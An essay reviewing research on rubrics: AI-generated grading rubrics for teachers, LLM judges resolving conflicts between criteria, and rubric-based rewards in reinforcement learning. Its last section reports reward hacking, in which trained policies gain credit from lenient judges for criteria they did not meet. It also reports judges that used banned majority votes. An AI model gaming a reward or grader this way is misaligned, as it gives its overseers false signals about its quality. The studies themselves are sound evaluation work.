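The lowest rating concerns the choice of criteria, which probably matters more to a standard than any other choice. If a teacher wants another criterion but can't easily add one, the design of the software partly determines the criteria, even if the draft hasn't changed the teacher's mind. The average is only slightly below neutral, though, and the answers varied widely, so some teachers evidently managed to add the criteria they wanted.

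Riahi and colleagues published one of the drafts, for a ninth-grade program that draws a brick wall. It has six criteria, each with four levels worth 4 points down to 1. A program with irregular gaps between the bricks gets level 2 for its handling of rows and mortar and, if the errors are noticeable, level 2 for visual accuracy as well. With no other fault, it would score 20 out of 24, or 83%. If only one criterion covered the gaps, it would score 22, or 92%. Two of the criteria distinguish level 3 from level 2 mainly by whether errors are "minor" or "noticeable". The teachers gave the clarity of the levels one of their highest ratings, but anyone using this draft would still have to decide when a minor error becomes noticeable.

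Two groups thought the tool worked best for experienced teachers, who can correct its drafts, while another thought teachers with limited knowledge of a subject might benefit most. Both could be right, because a teacher new to programming gains the most from a ready list of criteria but is also the least likely to notice what it lacks. Nine of the 25 participants had never taught computer science.

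### Opinions about a draft and the choice of criteria

Teachers' opinions are good evidence of obstacles they ran into, such as a criterion they couldn't add, but much weaker evidence of who chose the criteria. A teacher who agrees that a rubric has the right focus areas may have wanted those areas beforehand or come to want them while reading the draft. In Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiments, people who saw a model's suggestions felt more confident even as their labels moved towards the model's.

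The workshop partly guarded against this, because the teachers wrote their own rubric before they saw a generated one. That makes their complaints about missing priorities more convincing. The published results cover the teachers' opinions, but don't compare the rubrics they wrote themselves with the versions they were finally willing to use. That comparison would have shown which of their own criteria they gave up.

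A larger study has the same gap. *Generative Artificial Intelligence as Evaluative Scaffolding* (Doria, Slaviero and colleagues, 2026) reports on 144 trainee primary school teachers in Italy who worked in small groups. Each group chose a skill from the national curriculum, wrote a four-level rubric for it, and then revised the rubric using AI feedback and an exemplar, a guide to what makes a good rubric. Afterwards, 79 of the students named AI as the most useful aid in improving the rubric, 61 named AI and the exemplar together, and only 3 named the exemplar alone. The students' average attitude towards AI rose from 4.12 to 4.84 on a six-point scale.

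The study had no comparison group, and the researchers measured the students' attitudes, not their rubrics. The results therefore can't show whether AI changed the groups' criteria or whether the revised rubrics were better. But each group submitted a rubric before and after using AI, so comparing the two might still show whether AI changed the criteria.

### Grades under an instructor's rubric and a model's

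Two papers from 2024 compared grades based on instructor-written and AI-generated rubrics: *Grading Massive Open Online Courses Using Large Language Models* (Golchin, Garuda and colleagues) and *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (Impey, Wenger and colleagues). Both used the same ten students' answers to each of 12 questions from three free online courses. The instructor wrote a model answer and a rubric for each question and graded all 120 answers. GPT-4 then graded them in three ways: with only the model answer, with the instructor's rubric added, and with a rubric that GPT-4 had drafted from the model answer.

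Impey and colleagues measured the difference from the instructor's grades as a root mean square:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - t_i)^2}$$

The published figures match a calculation in which $g_i$ is GPT-4's average grade on question $i$, $t_i$ is the instructor's average, and $n$ is the number of questions in the course. A lower figure means closer agreement.

| Course | Points per question | Model answer only | With instructor's rubric | With GPT-4's rubric |
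|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 9 (one question: 6) | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Astrobiology | 10 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| History and philosophy of astronomy | 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

GPT-4's grades were closer to the instructor's with either rubric than with the model answer alone, and neither rubric was consistently better. The courses used different scales, so an error of 0.49 in history and philosophy is about 12% of the marks, while an error of 0.37 in astrobiology is only about 4%. Many of the history and philosophy questions were open to speculation, which makes it hard for anyone to write a precise rubric. On one of them, the instructor gave an average of 2.4 out of 4, while GPT-4 gave 2.95 with its own rubric and 3.1 with the instructor's.

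The averages can also hide errors on individual answers. If two students deserved 4 and 8 but received 8 and 4, the average would still be 6, so the error would be zero. An example from Golchin and colleagues shows a similar problem within a single grade. The instructor's rubric for a three-part question on telescopes allows 3, 2 or 0 points for each part. GPT-4 awarded 2, 3 and 1. The total of 6 matched the instructor's grade, even though the rubric has no one-point level.

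The drafted rubrics also worked less well with a weaker judge. On one astrobiology question, the instructor gave an average score of 7.9. GPT-4 gave an average of 7.5 using the rubric it had drafted, but the older GPT-3.5 gave an average of about 5 with the same rubric.

These results don't transfer easily to a tool like the one in Teams, because GPT-4 worked from an expert's model answer, and a teacher who types a title and a short description gives the software far less information. *Exploring the use of Artificial Intelligence in rubric production*, from the University of Turku, found that generated rubrics varied a lot and were generally stricter than those people wrote. But in the astronomy courses, GPT-4 with its own rubric gave a higher average than the instructor on 9 of the 12 questions. So a teacher can't count on generated rubrics to be consistently too strict or too lenient.

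Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of grades with a current model. The nearest recent study, *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (Xia, Yuruk and colleagues, 2026), compares feedback instead. GPT-5.1 wrote feedback on 207 middle-school students' answers to a question about which of four gases could be the same substance. It did this twice for each answer, once with a five-item rubric by science education experts and once with a rubric it had derived from a learning progression, which describes the stages through which students' understanding usually develops. Here the stages ran from a bare claim to a full explanation with evidence and reasoning.

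Two people rated the feedback from 0 to 2 on ten qualities, such as clarity and accuracy, and found no significant difference on any of them. But most averages were close to 2, and all 414 pieces of feedback got full marks for accuracy, so the ratings left little room for a difference to appear.

One of the published examples shows a difference that matters for teaching. A student had written that gases A and B could be the same because they have the same properties. Under the experts' rubric, GPT-5.1 pointed out the mistake, then asked which gases do match and why flammability and density identify a substance better than volume does. Under the derived rubric, it only asked the student to compare A and B again. Both replies received full marks, although only the first raised the idea that some properties identify a substance and others don't. Two of the experts' five criteria cover that idea.

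### How many teachers use generated rubrics, and whether they save time

Many teachers now use AI, but there seems to be no published count of how many use it to write rubrics. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reports a Gallup finding that 59% of US school educators had used AI tools in the previous year. In SCALE Initiative's *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using MagicSchool*, Stanford researchers examined about 87,000 of MagicSchool's heaviest users. The middle and high school teachers in this group used it mainly for teaching materials, feedback and assessment, which include much more than rubrics.

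Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms*, followed 2,891 teachers who used Colleague AI, a similar platform, in 12 Washington State districts. Lesson planning made up 60% to 99% of use in every district, leaving a fairly small share for the rubric generator, automatic grading, slides and everything else. But the platform counts chatbot conversations as lesson planning, and these can include requests for rubrics. Some of the report's authors work for Colleague AI.

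The usual argument for these tools is that they save time. In the Gallup survey, 64% of the educators who used AI said it freed time for the most important parts of their job. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* gives less encouraging figures from YouGov, in which 35% of teachers work fewer hours and 55% work the same. Both can be true if teachers spend the time they save on other work. Neither result is specifically about rubrics.

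A better argument for starting from a generated rubric is that, for many assignments, the teacher would otherwise probably use an old rubric, a borrowed one or none at all. The workshop teachers said they rarely wrote rubrics from scratch, because it takes too long and the levels are hard to define. A draft based on the teacher's own description might reflect their aims better than a rubric somebody else wrote for a different class. The workshop teachers also thought the generated rubrics would help students understand how their work would be graded.

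### Local aims and uniform criteria

Whether that advantage is real depends on how much teachers revise. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a randomised trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Some teachers received an AI assistant for ten weeks and used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students found lessons less interesting and enjoyable than the other students did. Achievement did not change overall, but it fell among students of teachers whose classes already had lower marks.

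Alp Sungu, who led the trial, suspects that stronger teachers revise what the AI writes while weaker teachers use it as it is. He also thinks that teachers lose their personal voice when their materials become uniform. Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the materials. The trial also did not focus on rubrics. If the first guess is right, the students who most need protection, those with weaker teachers, would get the least from a rule that teachers must approve each rubric.

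Some evidence suggests that regular users engage more with the drafts. Esbenshade and colleagues found that frequent users of Colleague AI were more likely than others to follow up on its answers, for example by asking for changes. This may be because practice encourages teachers to revise, or because teachers who like revising use the platform more.

A generated rubric can leave out what a particular class has been taught. Suppose a history teacher has spent three weeks on how to tell whether a source is reliable, then asks for a rubric for "an essay on the causes of the First World War". The generator will probably suggest a thesis, evidence, organisation and grammar. The teacher can add a criterion on judging sources, but has to remember to do so. If thousands of teachers accept the same four criteria, they will all grade for the same general qualities, whatever their classes have studied.

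Uniform criteria also have advantages. The same essay should not pass in one classroom and fail in another, and Google's raters agreed with each other much more when they shared a rubric. Official standards already make schools more alike, and teachers can enter them into the generator. But public bodies adopt those standards openly, and teachers and parents can read them and object. They would probably not get that chance when a company updates the model behind its generator. A school that wants common criteria could have its teachers agree on a few first, then use the generator to adapt them to each assignment.

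If generated rubrics vary as much as the Turku study found, two teachers at the same school could receive different rubrics for the same essay, neither of which covers what their students have just learned.

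## What a rubric leaves for the judge to decide

Even if a school's teachers write one rubric together and use it in every class, their grades might still depend on something nobody wrote down. They can define every criterion exactly without settling which of two pieces of work should score higher when each is better on a different criterion.

### Two answers about getting to campus

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone asking, "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one way to go. The rubric has four criteria, and the verdict on each is beyond dispute.

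| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Resulting scores | | | A 0.70, B 0.30 | A 0.30, B 0.70 |

The cough rubric had fixed weights, so swapping them meant changing the rubric. This rubric allows both weightings and any in between. A judge that names a winner has therefore relied on something the rubric doesn't specify, as the judges in *RubricBench* did when they made up tie-breakers for human-written rubrics.

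Pan and colleagues use a formal test for whether a verdict follows from the rubric. Let $x_k$ be 1 if only answer A meets criterion $k$, −1 if only answer B meets it, and 0 if they do equally well. If $W$ is the set of permitted weightings, the smallest and largest possible differences between the two scores are

$$\underline{u} = \min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \overline{u} = \max_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k$$

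Answer A wins only if $\underline{u}$ is above zero, and answer B only if $\overline{u}$ is below zero. Otherwise, the rubric does not determine a winner.

In the campus example, let $a$ be the combined weight of the first two criteria. The other two have a combined weight of $1 - a$, so the difference between the scores is $a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$. Since $a$ can range from 0.30 to 0.70, the difference can range from −0.40 to 0.40, and neither answer wins under every allowed weighting. If the author also required the first two criteria to have at least 55% of the weight, the difference would range from 0.10 to 0.40, and Answer A would win without the author setting any exact weights.

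A judge has to weigh a rubric's criteria against each other only when each of two answers is better on at least one criterion. If one answer is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, it wins under any weighting that gives every criterion some weight. Economists call this Pareto dominance.

Many systems avoid choosing weights by counting all criteria equally. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as typical of rubric-based judges, and objects that a criterion such as tone is much harder to judge reliably than a length limit. Equal weighting is legitimate if somebody chooses it deliberately, although it leaves the campus example tied at 0.50. It is harder to defend when it is only a software default or a habit of the judge.

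### Judges that had a complete rule

TradeoffBench, a benchmark in the same paper by Pan and colleagues, tests whether judges recognise conflicts between criteria. Its tasks are simple enough for a program to check, such as deciding which of 66 and 11 is larger. The five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers give 66, but one exceeds the word limit and the other omits a required supporting fact.

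In the main test, the judges saw only a list showing which answer, if either, was better on each criterion, so they could not misread the answers themselves. Their instructions covered every possible result. They were to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, call the answers equal if they tied on every criterion, and call the comparison undetermined if each answer was better on some criterion. The instructions prohibited weights, priorities and majority votes.

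Six openly available models, running without step-by-step reasoning, made no mistakes on the 2,566 pairs with a dominant answer or the 289 equal pairs, but did much worse on the 1,345 conflicts.

| Model | Conflicts in which it named a winner | Conflicts in which it chose the same answer after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
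| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

For the last column, the researchers swapped the labels A and B and ran the test again. A judge with a consistent preference should choose the same answer both times. In 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose the same label both times, which meant choosing a different answer. Much of its 81% seems to reflect the order of the answers rather than a consistent view of what matters. But the six models also made 577 choices that stayed the same after the swap, and all of them followed a majority vote of the criteria, which the instructions had banned.

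Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. Three models that reasoned before answering, including two from the first test, broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. They also got every dominant and equal pair right, so they weren't calling everything undetermined. With reasoning off and the other settings unchanged, the same models made 376 consistent majority choices.

### When there is no rule to follow

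Pan and colleagues then gave GPT-6.1-sol, a leading OpenAI model, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. Under the explicit rule, it called all 400 comparisons undetermined. When the instructions left the trade-offs open, it could still answer "undetermined", but it named a winner 176 times. In 119 of those 176 cases (29.8% of all 400), it stated no basis for settling the conflict. The researchers counted a remark that one criterion outweighed another, or that one answer met more criteria, as a basis, but not a bare statement that an answer was better overall.

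GPT-6.1-sol also tended to follow the majority of criteria. It named a winner in only 5% of conflicts where each answer was better on one criterion, but in 66% of two-against-one conflicts and 96% of four-against-one conflicts. When it named a winner in these uneven conflicts, it always chose the answer that was better on more criteria. If the outnumbered criterion were correctness, counting criteria would reward a wrong answer for being complete, brief and well formatted.

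The 29.8% figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary grading, because the researchers deliberately selected conflicts. They also changed the output format along with the instructions. In a smaller test on answers to real requests, GPT-6.1-sol found only 37 conflicts. It named a winner in 36 of them and stated a basis for 29 of those choices.

Better models solve the problem of following a rubric's rules, but not the problem of incomplete rules. The campus rubric's author never decided whether the range of options matters more than brevity. A capable judge may guess, perhaps correctly, what the author would have wanted, but it can't find the answer in the rubric.

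Even with a complete rule, a judge can disagree with people because it rates the answers differently on individual criteria. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the explicit rule and tested it on 23 pairs of real answers where four people had agreed that the criteria conflicted. The model still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts because it judged that one answer dominated the other.

People disagree with each other in the same way. In MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to 2,707 comparisons. The winner contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of cases when the rule used that person's own verdicts on the criteria, and in 28.8% when it used the average verdicts of the other three people. Part of the gap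 may be a halo effect, in which someone who likes an answer marks it up on every criterion. Even so, the result evidently depends heavily on who assesses the criteria, however clear the rule for combining their verdicts.

### Borderline cases and interpretive authority

Besides omitting weights, a rubric may leave the judge to interpret its wording. A criterion may contain a word with several meanings, such as "harmful", which could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, or a word with one meaning but no sharp boundary, such as "tall". Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that language models often choose one reasonable interpretation and present the result as if there were no other interpretations.

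A rubric's author can specify that "harmful" means emotional harm, but some cases will still fall near the boundary. If the judge must answer yes or no, it has to draw the line itself, which is partly a judgment about values. The verdict then looks like a simple application of the rubric, so nobody notices the choice. People also lose a chance to discuss the case and improve the criterion. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the authority to interpret "harmful" has moved away from people who must answer for their interpretation and now lies with those who design and deploy the model.

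One example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is a rubric that OpenAI uses to detect political bias in ChatGPT. It refers to "legitimate viewpoints", but people from different political traditions disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate. The researchers make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often choosing one interpretation causes harm. They also accept that a model often has to settle on one to be useful.

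Human graders fill the same gaps, often without saying so. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud as they graded two assignments each. The lecturers judged the work as a whole, and many did not use the written criteria. Those who did mostly used them afterwards, to check, refine or justify a grade. The study covered only a small group of volunteers, but it suggests that a lecturer's written comments may not explain how they reached a grade either.

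Human markers, then, also fill gaps in a rubric silently. Models differ more clearly in scale. One lecturer's idea of a good argument affects that lecturer's students, and a second marker may disagree with it, but a single judge model can apply its interpretation to every answer in a benchmark or every essay in a school system. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that people often treat a model's answer as final, while institutions usually have procedures for appealing human decisions.

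Models may also fill a gap in a rubric more uniformly than people do. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination. All the graders had the question, the official grading regulation and a model answer. The regulation gives a correct conclusion 7 or 8 points out of 10 if the reasoning is good and 0 or 1 if it is unusable, but it does not cover correct answers that omit the decisive section of the law.

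Three of the essays had this fault. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Twenty-two models gave the three essays an average of at least 5, and another three gave them an average between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano's average, 2.3, was close to the strict examiner's, but it gave one of the essays 5.5.

Across all 15 essays, agreement among the three examiners was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. Agreement among the three models that the researchers studied most closely was 0.77. Without the three disputed essays, the figures were 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models, so nearly all of the difference between the two groups came from one gap in the regulation.

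The sample was only three essays, and the lenient "majority" among the examiners was two people against one. The 22 models also differed, with averages from 5.2 to 8.5. But candidates need roughly half marks to pass, so the strict examiner's interpretation could fail a candidate whom nearly all the models would pass. Grading by model would treat candidates more equally, but the Bar Council could then miss that its regulation needs another rule.

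*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other grading tasks. In some, what a level meant seemed to depend on conventions that the human raters knew but the rubric omitted, such as comparing an essay with those of other language learners. All the language-model judges then departed from the raters' scores in the same direction. They may have read the criteria too literally, but similar training or a reluctance to award top marks could also explain it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, however, cite a test of Anthropic's written principles in which judge models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity.

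The remaining difference is the record of reasons, where models may have an advantage because they can easily write a justification for every grade. In the Thai study, the three closely studied models named the missing section of the law in all nine of their justifications for the disputed essays, so a candidate could see exactly what the dispute was about. But the justifications could not cite a rule for how much the omission should matter, because the regulation had none.

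### What changes when people reword or split criteria

Rewriting the rubric can close some gaps, but it does not always bring a judge closer to human graders. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on work people had already graded. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares how two graders rank each pair of items.

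Some of the work was model outputs meant to follow 50 sets of instructions. Experts had rated each output from 1 to 5 overall and answered a yes-or-no question about each requirement. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts when both used the same kind of rubric.

| What the judge did | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave one overall rating | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Gave one overall rating after seeing three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
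| Answered all the yes-or-no questions together | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Answered each yes-or-no question separately | 0.464 | 0.445 |

The overall ratings and the yes-or-no answers are hard to compare, because a two-point scale produces many more ties than a five-point one. The last two rows allow a fairer comparison because the questions were the same. Agreement nearly tripled when the judge answered them one at a time rather than together, which had led it to lean heavily towards "yes". An editor who approved every question would not know which procedure the software used.

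Splitting a judgment into parts changes people's verdicts too. The same experts rated the outputs overall and answered the yes-or-no questions, but rankings based on the share of "yes" answers correlated with their overall rankings at a tau of only about 0.54. The experts apparently did not weight every requirement equally when they judged an output as a whole.

Huynh and colleagues also revised rubrics for student essays by adding context and three sample essays. In one set of essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human graders on word choice from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes. Still, a revision that helps one judge may not help another. *PReMISE* (2026) evaluates the rubric and the judge together, as one measuring instrument. Selecting rubrics for how well they fitted human preferences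 raised judges' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

However, agreement with people is not a sufficient goal. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a judge for its agreement with a panel tends to exclude models that share the minority's interpretation. *PReMISE* adds that raters can agree closely when using a rubric that is still easy to exploit, which matters when a model trains on the scores.

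### Declared weights, deferral and their cost

An author who doesn't want to fix exact weights can declare a range. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a collection of 30,425 comparisons in which people judged two language models on four criteria (task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety) and chose an overall winner. The researchers used these people's verdicts on the criteria, not a judge model's.

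| Rule for naming a winner | Comparisons decided | Decisions that contradicted the person's overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| One answer must dominate | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Each weight may be from 20% to 40% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Each weight may be from 10% to 40%, but safety may have up to 55% | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Equal weights | 87.8% | 1.9% |

When each weight must be between 20% and 40%, a model that is better on three criteria beats one that is better only on the fourth, because the three together weigh at least 60%. If a model is better on two criteria, worse on one and equal on the fourth, the rule leaves the comparison undecided, because the two could weigh as little as 40% together and the one could also weigh 40%. The third rule allows safety alone to block a verdict, because safety could weigh 55% against 45% for the rest. An author can therefore protect a criterion without saying exactly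 how much it matters.

Rules that decide more comparisons also contradict people more often. The weight range of 20% to 40% decided 756 comparisons that dominance had left open, and it contradicted 3.9% of the choices people made when they picked an overall winner. Equal weights decided many more, but contradicted people in 291 of 2,725 additional cases, or about 11%. The majority vote that judges had used against instructions would have matched people's choices in about nine in ten of these cases. A benchmark builder could reasonably adopt it, provided they announced it so that others could object.

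People who find it hard to state weights could instead choose between sample answers, and a program could work out which weights fit their choices. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 people from MultiPref, using up to four conflicts per person. The inferred weights settled only 110 more of 4,847 comparisons. The person had a preference in 106 of those, and the weights contradicted it in 16. Two people's choices fitted no permitted set of weights. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have had a sensible standard that a weighted sum cannot represent, such as rejecting any unsafe answer, however good it is otherwise.

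Judges and human graders also need to be allowed to give more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forcing raters to choose one option with letting them mark every option they find reasonable. Suppose a person and a model are asked whether a comment is toxic, and both think "yes" and "no" are defensible. If each must choose one, the person may say "yes" and the model "no", and they will appear to disagree. In an experiment with five commercial models that rated comments for toxicity, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for such cases.

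A system can also look for borderline cases itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation process where a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who write the policy. This could reveal unclear wording, but it might miss a gap like the one in the Thai regulation, which most models filled in the same way. Having two people independently grade a few of the same cases would be a useful second check.

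Pan and colleagues recommend separating the steps. A judge or a person assesses the criteria, a program works out whether the rubric determines a winner, and a log records any assumption someone adds to choose a winner when the rubric doesn't. The log would show who decided that safety could outweigh everything else, but not whether the judge had assessed safety correctly.

The drawback is that many cases remain undecided. With weights between 20% and 40%, 5,937 of the HUMAINE comparisons still had no winner. Some were plain ties, but reviewing all of them at two minutes each would take a person almost 200 hours. Researchers comparing models could report those cases as undecided, but a teacher still has to grade every student.

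## Rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning

A training run has to score every answer, usually several for each question, and it uses those scores to change the model that wrote them. Whatever earns points then appears more often in later answers, including answers to questions that no rubric covers.

### One training step

Most of the experiments below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores each one against the rubric. A program then compares each score with the group's average:

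$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The value $A_i$ is called the advantage. The program adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes three answers to the patient whose cough has lasted three weeks. The rubric still gives 5 points for the warning signs, 3 for the likely causes and 2 for plain language.

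| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lists the warning signs and causes in medical jargon | Signs, causes | 0.8 | +1.22 |
| B: explains the causes in plain language | Causes, plain language | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: asks in plain language whether the patient smokes | Plain language | 0.2 | −1.22 |

The policy becomes more likely to write answers like A and less likely to write answers like C. Asking about smoking still earns no credit, so two answers that differed only in that question would get the same reward and the same advantage. In this group, training discourages the question because it happens to appear in the lowest-scoring answer. An unlisted behaviour becomes more or less common depending on which listed behaviours accompany it.

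Now suppose a doctor adds the question about smoking as a fourth criterion, worth 5 points. The rewards become 8/15, 5/15 and 7/15, and the advantages become +1.07, −1.34 and +0.27. Training now encourages answer C, although none of the three answers has changed.

Real rubrics have the same gaps. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how the rubric reward changed when a model's answers to 300 clinical cases were edited. Adding the name of a relevant item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by only 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade the test. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so neither dangerous edit had a clearly larger effect than rewording.

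### What rubric rewards improved

Gunjal and colleagues used this procedure to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on their medical and science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. They tried two ways of combining the criteria, and a single overall rating from the judge worked better than a weighted sum.

The simplest alternative tested against the rubrics was a rating from 1 to 10 with no rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over it of up to 31% on the medical benchmark HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

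A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench questions, helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Training with the plain rating led to a score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and to 32.0% with a rubric drafted without one. Rubrics drafted from reference answers reached 35.9%, and the physicians' own rubrics reached 34.8%. Either a reference answer or a rubric alone therefore added about eight points, and the two together added twelve.

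GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench results, so the policy may have gained some points by learning what that model scores highly. This can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, where answers are either right or wrong, but that gain was much smaller.

Before training began, people could have changed the standard by correcting the reference answers, rewriting the drafting prompt, choosing another judge or, for the weighted sum, giving the four labels different values. Changing the labels might have had little effect under the single rating. In one comparison, the trained model scored 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them, a difference that could easily be noise. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. The researchers suggest that drafting models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

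Once training starts, a single pass through 20,000 questions produces about 320,000 answers. Someone could still read a sample and stop the run, but the method doesn't require anyone to.

### Rubrics taken from published papers

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses published scientific papers as the reference for training a model to write research plans. Such plans are hard to test because carrying one out can take months. Llama-4-Maverick read each paper and extracted up to three research goals, each with a reference solution and a draft rubric of 15 items. Claude-4-Sonnet cut the rubrics to ten items and chose the best goal from each paper. The machine-learning set had 6,872 training goals.

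The policy, Qwen3-30B, received only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model judged the plan and also received the rubric, the reference solution and seven general guidelines, which include giving specific detail, justifying the plan, avoiding ethical problems and being efficient in cost and effort. The judge counted a rubric item as met only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of these guidelines. The reward was the share of items met, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or ignored the required format.

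After training, 25 machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair.

| What the experts compared | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
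| Feasibility, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is better evidence of real improvement than a rubric score, because people who had not written the rubrics judged the plans as a whole. But the average rating rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and the plans became harder to carry out.

The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, which is reassuring about the items included but does not test whether any were missing. Some items may have copied the paper's own solution. For example, one goal was to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. Its rubric requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use a tool, although the goal does not mention one. A plan that used an equally good alternative would lose a tenth of its score. Google's drafts similarly rejected correct fixes that differed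 from the known one.

People had more influence on this standard than the automatic extraction suggests. The researchers wrote the guidelines, drawing on known weaknesses of AI-generated research ideas, and added the word limit after early plans grew too long. In a test with a smaller policy, removing the guidelines from the reward lowered the final score from 29.7% to 19.8%, and removing the paper-specific rubrics lowered it to 20.9%. The final scoring used both, so removing either was bound to lower the score, but the seven general guidelines evidently mattered about as much as the thousands of extracted rubrics.

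The experts noticed that the plans had become less feasible, but by then the model was finished. Rewriting the rubric might not have helped, because the guidelines already asked for efficiency and the judge applied that requirement badly. During training, the judge's efficiency scores rose, while scores from Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger model applying the same guidelines, fell.

### When the judge is wrong

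A policy can raise its reward without improving in two ways, which need different remedies. First, the judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet, such as accepting "see a doctor if you are worried" when the cough rubric requires warning signs. Second, the rubric itself may be flawed, so that the policy learns to omit the question about smoking even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. A better judge would not fix this.

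In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any disagreement had to come from the judges.

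Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share of false credit rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over time.

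The judges made the same kinds of mistake. They counted a partly met requirement as fully met, treated something the answer only implied as stated, or gave credit for mentioning the right topic without making the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same.

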